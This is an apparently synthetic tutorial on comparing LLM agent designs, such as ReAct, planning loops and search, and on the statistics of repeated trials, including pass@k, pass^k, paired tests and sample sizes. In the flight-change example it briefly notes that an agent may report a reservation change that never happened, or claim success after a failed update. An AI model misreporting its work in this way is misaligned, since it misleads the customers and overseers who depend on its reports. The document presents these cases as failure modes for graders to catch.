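# Comparing LLM agent designs over repeated trials: ReAct, planning agents and minimal loops

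## Agent designs and what a fair comparison holds fixed

A language model agent is a computer program that repeatedly calls a large language model to choose the next action, then carries out that action. A language model only turns text into more text, so it needs the surrounding program to look up a reservation or edit a file. The program gives the model a list of available tools, runs whichever one the model picks, and adds the output to the model's input for the next call.

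An agent's design, or architecture, is the control flow around the model, which determines when the model reasons, whether it plans, when it acts and when it sees results. Researchers have proposed many designs since 2022, usually arguing for a new one by showing that it solves a larger share of some set of tasks than an older one. These comparisons can easily mislead, because agents that differ in design tend to differ in other ways too, and the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next.

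All the software around the model is called the harness, or scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness and divides the harness into six parts: what the model observes, what stays in its context, the control loop, the interface for actions, the store of files and other state, and the checks on the whole system. Here, "design" mostly means the control loop, but swapping one harness for another usually changes the other five parts as well.

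A task is one problem with a checkable outcome, and a scenario is a family of tasks in one setting. A trial is one attempt at a task from a fresh start. A grader decides whether the trial succeeded, preferably by checking the state of the world rather than what the agent wrote. For example, if an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database (Anthropic, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*). *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used customer-service benchmark, follows this principle. Its airline scenario has 50 tasks, and a trial can succeed only if the database ends up exactly as it should.

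### Six designs

The act-only loop is the minimal agent.

```
history = instructions + task
repeat at most N times:
    action = model(history)
    if action is "finish": stop
    observation = run(action)
    history = history + action + observation
```

Each `model(...)` is one call to the language model. The limit N keeps a stuck agent from running forever. In τ-bench, N was 30 actions, including messages to the customer.

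ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", adds a written thought.

```
repeat at most N times:
    thought, action = model(history)
    if action is "finish": stop
    observation = run(action)
    history = history + thought + action + observation
```

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, treat a thought as a special kind of action that changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation. It is only added to the history, where it can influence later steps. To get an act-only baseline, they removed only the thoughts from the worked examples in the prompt. They had the model think before every action in question answering, but let it choose when to think in long text games and online shopping.

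In plan-then-execute, the model writes the whole list of steps before anything happens.

```
plan = planner(task)
results = empty
for each step in plan:
    results = results + execute(step, results)
answer = solver(task, plan, results)
```

In ReWOO, a strict version introduced by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), every line of the plan names a tool and a slot for its result, such as #E1, and later lines can refer to that slot before it is filled. The `execute` part varies widely between systems. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) mentions a plain loop of ordinary code, a small model that picks the tool for each step, and a complete ReAct agent that works on one step at a time.

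Planning with replanning lets results change the plan.

```
plan = planner(task)
results = empty
while plan has steps left and budget remains:
    results = results + execute(first step, results)
    plan = replanner(task, remaining steps, results)
answer = solver(task, results)
```

Some harnesses call the replanner after every step, others only after a failure or once the plan has run out.

A hierarchical planner assigns subgoals instead of single steps. The orchestrator is one model call or a series of them, and each worker is usually an agent with its own loop.

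```
subgoals = orchestrator(task)
reports = empty
for each subgoal in subgoals:
    reports = reports + worker(subgoal)
answer = orchestrator(task, reports)
```

Search tries several plans and keeps the best result.

```
plans = planner(task, number = m)
for each plan in plans:
    attempt = execute(plan) in a fresh copy of the environment
    store attempt
answer = judge(task, all attempts)
```

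This last design needs an environment that the harness can copy or reset. That is easy for a folder of code but hard for a live booking system, where three attempts might leave three bookings.

The pseudocode for the last three designs follows *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), which also tested an intermediate design. In that design, a planner writes a plan and the harness pastes it into the prompt of an ordinary ReAct loop, but the model doesn't have to follow it. "Planning agent" can therefore mean an agent that receives a plan as advice or one whose control flow is set by the plan, and the two may perform differently.

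### One flight change under three designs

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move reservation R7 to flight 101 on Friday, or to the next direct flight that day if 101 is full, and says which card to charge. Flight 101 is full. The tools in this invented example come from τ-bench's airline scenario. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) lists their arguments. For instance, `update_reservation_flights` takes a reservation, a cabin, the new flights and a payment method.

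In the act-only loop, the model first calls `get_reservation_details` and learns the route and cabin. It then tries to update the reservation to flight 101 and gets an error. Next it searches for direct flights, moves the reservation to flight 205, the next departure, and tells the customer. This takes five model calls, each producing little more than a tool name and some arguments. The design is weakest right after the error, because nothing makes the model work out what the error implies. It may send the same request again, pick the wrong later flight, or report a change that never took place.

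ReAct also takes five calls if the harness collects the thought and the action in the same call. After the error, the model writes that flight 101 is full, that the customer will accept the next direct flight, and that it still has to look up Friday's departures. The search then follows from text already in the history. However, the thoughts add output to every call, including the first, where there is little to think about. Yao and Zhao's team also found that the ReAct agent repeatedly failed by getting stuck in a loop of earlier thoughts and actions.

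Under a fixed plan, the planner writes three steps: fetch the reservation, update it to flight 101 in the same cabin, and report to the customer. Ordinary code runs the first two steps, and a second model call writes the report. If flight 101 had a free seat, this would have been the cheapest way to do the job. Because the flight is full, the update returns an error, and the plan has no step for handling it. The report may admit the failure or wrongly claim success, but the reservation is unchanged either way, so a grader that inspects the database records a failure. The planner could have prepared for this, since the customer mentioned the fallback, but the plan would have needed a branch and a rule for choosing from a list of flights the planner had not yet seen.

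| Design | Model calls if 101 has a seat | Model calls if 101 is full | Result if 101 is full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act-only loop | 3 | 5 | Moved to 205, if the model reads the error correctly |
| ReAct | 3, with thoughts | 5, with thoughts | Moved to 205, if the thoughts do not loop |
| Fixed plan | 2 | 2 | Reservation unchanged |
| Replanning after a failure or at the plan's end | 2 | 4 | Moved to 205, if the new plan is sound |
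| Replanning after every step | 3 | 5 | Moved to 205, if the new plan is sound |

The call counts for the planning designs assume that ordinary code carries out each step. If a model does it instead, the saving in calls can disappear. The plan-and-execute baseline in *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) prompts a model separately for every subtask, with the original question, the context so far and a description of the subtask. With that approach, the easy case of the flight change would take four calls (one for the plan, two for the steps and one for the report), compared with three for the plain loop.

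Calls are not the whole bill either. The commercial interfaces that Xu and colleagues describe keep no memory between calls, so a loop has to send its entire history again each time. Xu and colleagues worked out what this costs. Say the instructions, examples and question take up *p* tokens (the word fragments in which models read and providers charge), each step adds *s* tokens, and the task needs *k* steps. In slightly simplified form:

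- a loop reads *kp* + *sk*(*k* − 1)/2 tokens in total;
- a fixed plan reads about 2*p* + *ks*, once for the planner and once for the solver.

With *p* = 2,000 and *s* = 200, the loop uses 12,000 input tokens for a five-step task and the plan uses 5,000. At twenty steps, the loop uses 78,000 and the plan 8,000, because the loop's second term grows with the square of the number of steps. The formula assumes that the tools don't call a model and that the first plan works. Still, input does account for most of the cost of a looping agent. In τ-bench's retail scenario, it made up 95.9% of the cost of a GPT-4o agent, mainly because of a long system prompt.

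### The usual case for each design

LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2024), a post from a company that makes software for building agents, sets out the standard case for planning. A planning agent makes fewer calls to the large model, can use smaller models for individual steps, and has to reason through the whole task, whereas ReAct needs a call for every tool use and works on one sub-problem at a time. Del Rosario and colleagues add predictability, since a person can inspect the list of actions before any of them runs. They also concede that a rigid plan is a weakness when it is wrong and the harness cannot revise it, as in the example of the full flight.

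The argument for ReAct, by contrast, is that every action can depend on the latest observation, so an unexpected result adds a step instead of making the whole task fail. The usual complaint is that the agent drifts off task or keeps retrying a call that has already failed.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* also favors minimal loops. It advises developers to start with the simplest thing that could work and add complexity only when it demonstrably improves outcomes, because the most successful teams Anthropic had worked with used simple patterns. The τ-bench team left planning methods out of its customer service experiments because they might be too slow when a person is waiting.

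Nearly all of this is reasoning from control flow and engineering experience. Arithmetic is almost enough to establish the claims about cost, but not the claim that planning makes an agent solve more tasks. That claim has less support than its frequency suggests. Del Rosario and colleagues cite LangChain's post for it, but the post reports no success rates.

### Function calling and models that reason unprompted

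The first ReAct agents acted by writing a line of text beginning with "Action". The harness had to parse that line, so a misplaced bracket could waste a step. Function calling removes the need for this parsing. The developer specifies each tool's name, purpose and arguments through the model's interface, and the model returns a structured request, which the harness can check and then run or reject.

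In a results table, "ReAct" often means ReAct in the old text format. τ-bench tested function calling against text-format ReAct and text-format act-only prompts. A gap between the two text formats can fairly be attributed to the thoughts. A gap between function calling and ReAct combines the effects of the thoughts and the action format, and providers have trained their models on function calling.

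Reasoning models narrow the difference between ReAct and act-only loops. They are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it, so they think before acting even in an act-only loop. The remaining differences from ReAct are that the harness does not ask for the thought and that, depending on the interface, the thought may not stay in the history for later steps. Guo and colleagues describe a broader trend of training planning, tool use and error recovery into models instead of building them around the models.

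Old results about written thoughts, whether or not they found a gain, may therefore not carry over to new models. In 2024 the τ-bench team gave function-calling agents a "think" tool and saw no gain. The team suggested that the models had perhaps not been trained for such reasoning, but today's models have been. A careful experiment now also has to hold the reasoning setting fixed, as Oota and colleagues did for each of their models.

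### What has to be equal

We can attribute a difference in success rate to the agent design only if everything else that affects success is the same. This requires checking at least the following:

- The model: its exact version, its sampling settings and how much it may reason before answering.
- The tools, with their descriptions and their limits. The limits are easy to miss. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, ran the same models in three harnesses, one of which kills any command after 30 seconds while the other two set no limit. Test suites often run for longer than that, and in these trials testing after the last edit went with roughly double the odds of solving the task.
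- Prompts and worked examples. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced ReAct's success on household text games to how closely the examples resembled the task, and not to the interleaving of thought and action. Xu and colleagues took the precaution of giving ReAct and ReWOO the same example questions, each written out in the format of its design.
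- The budget of steps and tokens. A cap of 30 actions is tighter if thoughts count as actions, and much looser if every worker under an orchestrator gets 30 of its own.
- The number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds half the time, three independent attempts include at least one success 87.5% of the time. A search agent that runs three plans enjoys that advantage before its planning has contributed anything, so it needs a retry-matched control: a simpler agent with as many attempts.
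- Network access. An agent on the open web may find a published solution to its task, and one in a sealed container has to work it out.
- Grading. Both agents need the same grader and the same criteria for success, and in conversational tasks the same simulated customer, because in τ-bench another language model plays that part and can be more or less helpful.

Experimenters can't always test designs under identical conditions, because a planner needs a planning prompt that a loop doesn't, and the same tool description may suit one design better than another. But they can put similar effort into each design and settle the prompts before the final runs. They can also report calls and tokens alongside success, so that readers can see whether a better score came from a better design or from more computation.

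### Comparing one component and comparing whole harnesses

Many published comparisons put the same model into several complete harnesses and compare the scores, without trying to isolate the design. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standard research harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. That result is useful to someone choosing a product, but it doesn't show which part of the product accounts for the 9.5-point difference. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) shows how much can differ at once. A minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single command-line tool and never trims its history, while Claude Code adds special tools for files, a long system prompt and automatic compression of old context.

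Zhang and colleagues conclude that for long tasks and models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. In their standard harness, six leading models spanned only 4.9 points, about half of what Opus 4.5 gained from changing harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a benchmark with the opposite result, where five harnesses around one model spanned 4.9 points and twelve models in one harness spanned 16.8. The ratio depends on which models and harnesses are compared, and comparing near-equal models will always make the harness look important. Zhang and colleagues' practical advice still holds, which is that experimenters should either use one harness for all models, or test every model with every harness and report how much of the variation comes from each and from their interaction. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) also want results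 reported for each pair of model and harness, along with tokens and waiting time.

A component comparison changes one part of the harness and keeps the rest fixed. It can test whether written thoughts or plans help, though even a small setting can change more than its name suggests. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on 15 of τ-bench's retail tasks, changing only the setting that selects the agent's strategy and keeping the tasks and the simulated customer fixed. ReAct came last for all three models, and GPT-4o's best and worst strategies were 27 points apart. But τ-bench's ReAct setting also replaces function calling with text, so the written thoughts may not be why it came last. The 27-point gap also amounts to only four tasks, each tried once per strategy. The paper estimates the noise from using single trials at about 13 points, and it found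 no statistically significant difference between the best and worst strategies for any of the three models.

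## How repeated trials become a success rate with error bars

A single success doesn't show whether an agent always solves a task or solves it only a third of the time, but repeated trials can. A run is one trial of every task in a set, and a rerun repeats it with nothing changed. After *m* runs, each task has *c* successes out of *m* trials. Success rates and their error bars are calculated from these counts.

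### Three success rates

The most common measure is pass@1, the expected success rate of a single trial, averaged over tasks. Its estimate is the average of *c*/*m*, the fraction of a task's trials that succeeded. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* trials of a task succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* succeed, both averaged over tasks. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench because customer service needs an agent that succeeds consistently.

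As long as *m* is at least *k*, the unbiased estimates are:

- pass@k: the average over tasks of 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)
- pass^k: the average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, which is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. The formulas count combinations of trials. For example, ten trials form 45 pairs. If five of the trials succeeded, 10 pairs consist of two successes, 10 of two failures and 25 of one of each. So pass^2 is 10/45, or 0.22, and pass@2 is 35/45, or 0.78.

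Putting the observed rate *c*/*m* straight into a power gives a biased estimate of pass@k, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. For pass^k, the resulting estimate is (*c*/*m*)^*k*, which is too high on average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, trace the error to drawing trials with replacement, which allows the same success to be counted twice. If a task's true success rate is 0.5 and the agent tries it ten times, this estimate of pass^2 averages 0.275, although the true value is 0.25.

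Now suppose two agents each try the same three tasks ten times.

| Agent | Successes on the three tasks | pass@1 | pass^2 | pass@2 | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 5, 0 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| B | 5, 5, 5 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.004 | 0.996 |

pass@1 is the same for both, but they are very different agents. Agent A is dependable on one task and useless on another. Agent B will almost certainly solve any of the three within five attempts, and will almost never solve one five times in a row.

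The example also shows that pass^k is not pass@1 to the power *k*. Squaring 0.5 gives 0.25 for both agents, far below agent A's 0.41. For *k* = 2, the true pass^k exceeds the square of the true pass@1 by the variance of the success rates across tasks, so the two are equal only if every task has the same success rate. Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and so passes three trials in a row with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. That holds for a single task, or for a set of tasks that all have a 75% success rate. If an agent always solves three tasks out of four and never solves the fourth, its pass@1 and pass^3 are both 75%.

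Reporting several values of *k* can therefore show what kind of improvement a change produced. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks. Training raised pass@1, but the difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant and the difference in pass@20 was almost zero. The training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

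Pass@k describes what a user gets only if something can identify the successful trial. Chen and colleagues had a model write 100 programs for each of 164 problems. At least one program passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems, but the program to which the model gave the highest average probability passed on only 44.5%. A search agent has the same problem when its judge has to choose among several attempts. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that program business software, omits pass@k on the grounds that engineers want an agent that works when they ask rather than after many retries.

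When an agent succeeds in none of its trials, the estimates of pass@k and pass^k are both zero, and so is the usual estimate of their standard error. That standard error understates the uncertainty, because an agent with a true success rate of 10% would fail all of its trials in a ten-trial run about 35% of the time.

### Two questions behind one error bar

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For an agent's average success rate, "the true value" could mean two things, and the standard error differs greatly between them.

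Let *V* be the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and let *W* be the average variance of single trials within a task. A task with success rate *q* contributes *q*(1 − *q*) to *W*, so tasks that always or never succeed contribute nothing. With *n* tasks and *m* trials of each, Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of the average success rate into two parts:

variance = *V*/*n* + *W*/(*nm*)

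With *n* = 50, *V* = 0.15 and *W* = 0.10, one trial per task gives a variance of 0.25/50 = 0.005 and a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. Running ten trials per task divides only *W* by ten, so the variance falls to 0.16/50 = 0.0032 and the standard error to 5.7 points. Even with unlimited trials, the standard error would be 5.5 points.

These figures apply to the agent's performance on tasks of this kind in general. They treat the 50 tasks as a random sample, which may happen to be easy or hard for this agent. If we only want to know how well the agent does on these 50 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty. *V*/*n* then drops out, and ten trials reduce the standard error from 4.5 points to 1.4.

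Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST, distinguish the same two quantities, using "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed set and "generalized accuracy" for performance on the wider population. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, two models may differ significantly in the first but not in the second. A company that wants to know whether a new harness passes its own test suite needs only benchmark accuracy. Researchers who conclude that planning helps with customer service are making a claim about generalized accuracy, so they need the larger error bar.

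A common mistake is to treat every trial as a new task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent on 20 tasks with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 20 trials per task, the correct calculation gave a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Pooling all 400 trials gave 2.5 points, and this figure would keep shrinking with every rerun of the same 20 tasks.

For claims about tasks in general, adding new tasks usually improves the estimate more than adding trials. In the example with 50 tasks, 500 trials gave a standard error of 5.7 points, whereas 100 tasks tried once each would give 5.0. Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that when task difficulty is spread evenly, two trials per task remove a third of the variance and four remove half, but no number of trials can remove more than two thirds. Repeated trials are still necessary for estimating *W* and for pass^k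 with *k* above 1, and they help more when comparing two agents.

All of this assumes that the tasks are independent draws from some population. Benchmark designers rarely draw tasks at random, and more trials cannot correct an unrepresentative mix. Tasks also come in families. Several coding tasks may share one repository, and an agent that misunderstands the repository may fail them all. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between scores within a family. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this correction tripled the standard error.

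### Scenarios as a third level

Success rates also vary between scenarios. A planner may do well with airline bookings but badly with retail returns. Milletarì and Kundu apply the same split one level up, with scenarios as the units in the average. If the variance between scenarios is *S* and an experiment covers *s* scenarios, the variance of the average gains a term *S*/*s*, which more tasks or trials per scenario can't reduce.

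In the Thinkingbox results, training raised pass@1 by an average of 9.0 points across five scenarios of about 100 tasks each, with gains ranging from 3.9 points in retail to 14.5 in banking support. If the question concerns only these five scenarios, the published standard errors combine to give a standard error of about 0.5 points for the average gain. If the five are treated as a sample of business work in general, the spread among them implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. With so few scenarios, the 95% interval also needs a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96, so it runs from roughly 4 to 14 points. Training very probably helps in other scenarios too, but five are too few to estimate the gain precisely. A benchmark with only two or three scenarios supports even weaker conclusions.

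### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

To compare two designs, experimenters need an error bar for the difference between their success rates. If both agents tried the same tasks, experimenters can use a paired comparison, in which they subtract one agent's success rate from the other's on each task and analyze the differences. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of the *n* differences divided by √*n*.

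Pairing helps because a task that is hard for one agent is usually hard for the other, and the subtraction cancels this shared difficulty. Suppose both agents have the same *V* and *W*, and their success rates have a correlation of *r* across tasks. Miller's formula then simplifies to

variance of the difference = (2*V*(1 − *r*) + 2*W*/*m*)/*n*

With the same 50 tasks and a correlation of 0.8, the standard errors in points are:

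| Estimate | 1 trial per task | 10 trials per task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, tasks of this kind | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| One agent, these 50 tasks only | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Difference, tasks of this kind, unpaired | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Difference, tasks of this kind, paired | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Difference, these 50 tasks only | 6.3 | 2.0 |

At ten trials per task, pairing halves the standard error, which would otherwise take four times as many tasks. Pairing also makes repeated trials more useful because it removes most of the variation between tasks. With single trials, most of the remaining variation is noise within tasks, which reruns reduce.

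Some experiments have only one success or failure per task for each agent. McNemar's test suits them. It ignores the tasks on which the two agents agree and counts the gains, which only the new agent solved, and the losses, which only the old one solved. The test statistic is

χ² = (gains − losses)²/(gains + losses)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 12 gains and 4 losses, χ² is 64/16 = 4.0, which is just significant (*p* = 0.046). But the formula is an approximation that needs larger counts. The exact version asks how often 16 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4, and the answer is 7.7% of the time. With so few disagreements, the exact version is the one to trust.

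Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, extended McNemar's test to repeated trials. They tested agents that operate a desktop computer, ran every task three times under each setting, and counted a task as solved only if all three trials succeeded. This measures reliability directly, but it counts an improvement from zero successes to two as no change. They therefore added the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the change in each task's number of successes. The test drops tasks with no change, ranks the rest by the size of the change, and adds up the ranks of the tasks that improved. If the setting made no difference, that sum should be about half the total of all the ranks.

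The two tests can give different results. When the team clarified the task instructions for the model Kimi, the average number of successes per task rose significantly, by 0.14, but the net increase of 9 fully reliable tasks was not significant. When they gave Kimi a plan drawn from its earlier attempts, the net increase of 19 fully reliable tasks was significant, but the average number of successes hardly changed. Such a plan may make outcomes more consistent without raising pass@1 much.

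The bootstrap gives error bars for pass^k and other measures whose error bars have no simple formula. With 50 tasks, a program draws 50 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every trial by both agents for each task it draws and recalculates the difference between the agents' scores. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages over many tasks.

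The kind of variation the interval covers depends on what the program draws. *BC-Bench* draws from the success rates of five complete runs, so its interval covers only run-to-run noise on a fixed set of tasks. The interval is also rough, because five values can form only 126 different samples, however many times the program draws.

### Showing that two agents are about equal

A difference that is not significant does not show that two designs perform equally well. The experiment may simply have been too small. To support a claim of equality, the experimenter should choose a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5. If it does, any difference is probably no larger than 5 points. (The standard formal test for equivalence uses a 90% interval, which is slightly less strict than the 95% one.)

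This often takes more data than people expect. In the paired example with ten trials per task, the standard error is 4.0 points, so the 95% interval extends 7.8 points to each side. Even if the two agents had identical scores, the experiment could not rule out a difference of 5 points. Doing so would take at least 123 tasks.

### Many comparisons at once

Six designs form 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the experimenter tested each pair at the 5% level, the expected number of false discoveries would be 0.75. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each pair must reach *p* < 0.0033. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14, and so on until one fails. Experimenters can also run fewer tests by choosing one design beforehand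 as the baseline and comparing the other five only with it, which takes five tests instead of 15.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used a threshold of 0.05 for all 48 tests in their tables. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results. About 30 were significant, so chance doesn't explain the overall pattern, but any single result close to the threshold is less certain than its *p*-value suggests.

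Reporting the best of many prompts or settings creates the same problem as running many statistical tests, even if no test is run, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Scoring the winning setting on a new set of runs removes that luck, and using new tasks also shows whether the setting only suited the original ones.

### How many runs an experiment needs

For a fixed set of tasks, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, derive the number of runs needed for each agent:

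*m* ≈ 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the success rate across identical runs, and δ is the true difference the experiment should be able to detect. The difference between two averages of *m* runs has a standard error of σ√(2/*m*). The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%. Adding 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, so it will detect a true difference of δ four times out of five.

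With σ = 1.5 points and δ = 2 points, the formula gives 2 × 2.25 × 7.84/4 = 8.8, so each agent needs 9 runs. Halving δ to 1 point quadruples the requirement, to 36 runs.

The value of 1.5 was the median in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, which used a benchmark of 500 tasks. Smaller benchmarks are noisier, because σ is roughly √(*W*/*n*). With 50 tasks and *W* = 0.10, σ is 4.5 points and detecting a 2-point difference takes 79 runs per agent. The total number of trials needed stays about the same, because the split between tasks and reruns has little effect on this kind of noise.

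The formula also assumes that σ is known and that success rates are normally distributed. In the team's data, 11 of 12 groups of ten runs passed a test for normality, although such a test has little power with only ten values. The formula is least reliable when it gives a very small number of runs. For a difference of 5 points, it gives two runs per agent, which is far too few to estimate σ, so an experimenter would need to know σ from earlier work.

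No number of runs on a fixed set can settle a claim about other tasks. For that, the experimenter has to work out the number of tasks, using Miller's formula for paired comparisons:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)²(2*V*(1 − *r*) + 2*W*/*m*)/δ²

With the values from the paired example, detecting a 5-point difference takes 251 tasks with ten trials each, or 816 tasks with one trial each. The second option uses about a third as many trials and makes sense when tasks are easy to write, but it can't be used to estimate pass^k for *k* above 1.

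### What makes trials independent

The formulas assume that one trial of a task does not affect another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that, in practice, this requires earlier attempts to leave the external state unchanged for later ones. If an agent moves an airline reservation to a new flight and the harness does not restore the database, the next trial begins with the task already done. Files, caches and login sessions can also carry over between trials.

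The agent's memory also needs a reset between trials. If an agent saves notes after a failure and reads them on its next attempt, the second trial tests a better-informed agent than the first. For designs that are meant to learn this way, the whole sequence of attempts is one trial, and each new trial must start with empty notes.

Trials may also share conditions that nobody intended to test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the same model in the same harness scored 6 points higher on a coding benchmark when its containers had no resource limits than when the limits were strict. If one agent runs under strict limits and the other does not, every trial has the same bias, so averaging cannot remove it. Anthropic also noticed informally that success rates changed with the time of day, and it recommends running at several times and on several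 days. It also makes sense to alternate the two agents on the same machines when comparing them.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that a shared condition of this kind makes pass^k higher than the average success rate raised to the power *k*, and proposes treating a large gap between the two as a warning sign. But ordinary differences in task difficulty produce the same gap, as agent A showed. Comparing the spread of success rates between runs with √(*W*/*n*) is a more specific check. If the spread is much larger, something is probably affecting many trials of a run at once.

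A model's output varies between runs even at temperature 0, a setting some experimenters use to avoid repeated trials. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at 0 it should always pick the most probable one. But rounding errors can change which token it picks, and these errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server processes at the same time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used temperature 0 with software that removes the effect of those other requests. All three models they tested this way still had a lower pass^3 than pass^1, so some tasks succeeded on one run and failed on another.

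Even perfect determinism would not help much, because ten identical trials contain no more information than one. Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the success rate itself. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions. At its normal temperature it scores 67% on average. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, which raises the score to 75% but makes the variance between questions five times as large. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

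A fixed random seed has similar limits. It can make a model repeat the same random choices, but those choices are still one draw out of many that the agent could have made. It also doesn't equalize chance between two designs, because their prompts differ from the first call, so the same random numbers lead to different tokens.

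## How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 agent setups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, to measure how much an agent's score varies when nothing about the agent changes. In each task, the agent receives a software project and a problem reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It has to change the code so that a set of automated tests passes.

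The twelve setups combine three models, two harnesses and two temperatures. Each setup was run ten times, for 60,000 trials in all. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model. DeepSWE-preview is the same model after further training on programming, and Devstral-2 is a larger programming model from Mistral AI. Each model ran at temperature 0 and at the temperature its developers recommend. The table gives each setup's average success rate, in percent, and the standard deviation between runs.

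| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst runs of the same setup were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The widest gap was for Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0, where one run solved 60.6% of the tasks and another 66.6%. Such gaps grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better measure of how reliable a single run is. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time. If a new design is 2 points better than an old one on average,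 it will still score lower in about one out of six comparisons based on a single run of each.

Reliably detecting a 2-point gain takes the nine runs per agent calculated earlier. A 1-point gain takes 36, though this ranges from 8 for the least noisy setup to 51 for the noisiest. Nine runs each of two agents would use about 3.8 billion tokens, based on the average across the 60,000 trials, which used 25.6 billion in total.

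Temperature 0 did not make the runs more alike. The standard deviation was as high as at the recommended temperature in two of the six pairs of setups and higher in the other four, though ten runs are too few to show that the increase is real. DeepSWE-preview's success rate did change, falling by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview scored 10.5 points higher than Qwen3-32B at the recommended temperatures but 3.1 points lower at temperature 0.

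Stronger agents' scores vary less between runs on the same benchmark. If an agent solves 95% of the 500 tasks on average, and outcomes on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation between its runs can't be much above 1 point. But the scores of two designs that both average around 95% can't differ by much either.

### How one token can change the outcome

Every token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so after the first difference two runs are continuing different texts. The first difference usually comes very early. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, its median position was the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was the ninth token at temperature 1.0 and the 32nd at temperature 0. All four medians fall within about the first 1% of the trial.

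One task asks the agent to add a method to Paginator, a class in the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages, so that a program can loop over the pages directly. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file whose location it had assumed, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

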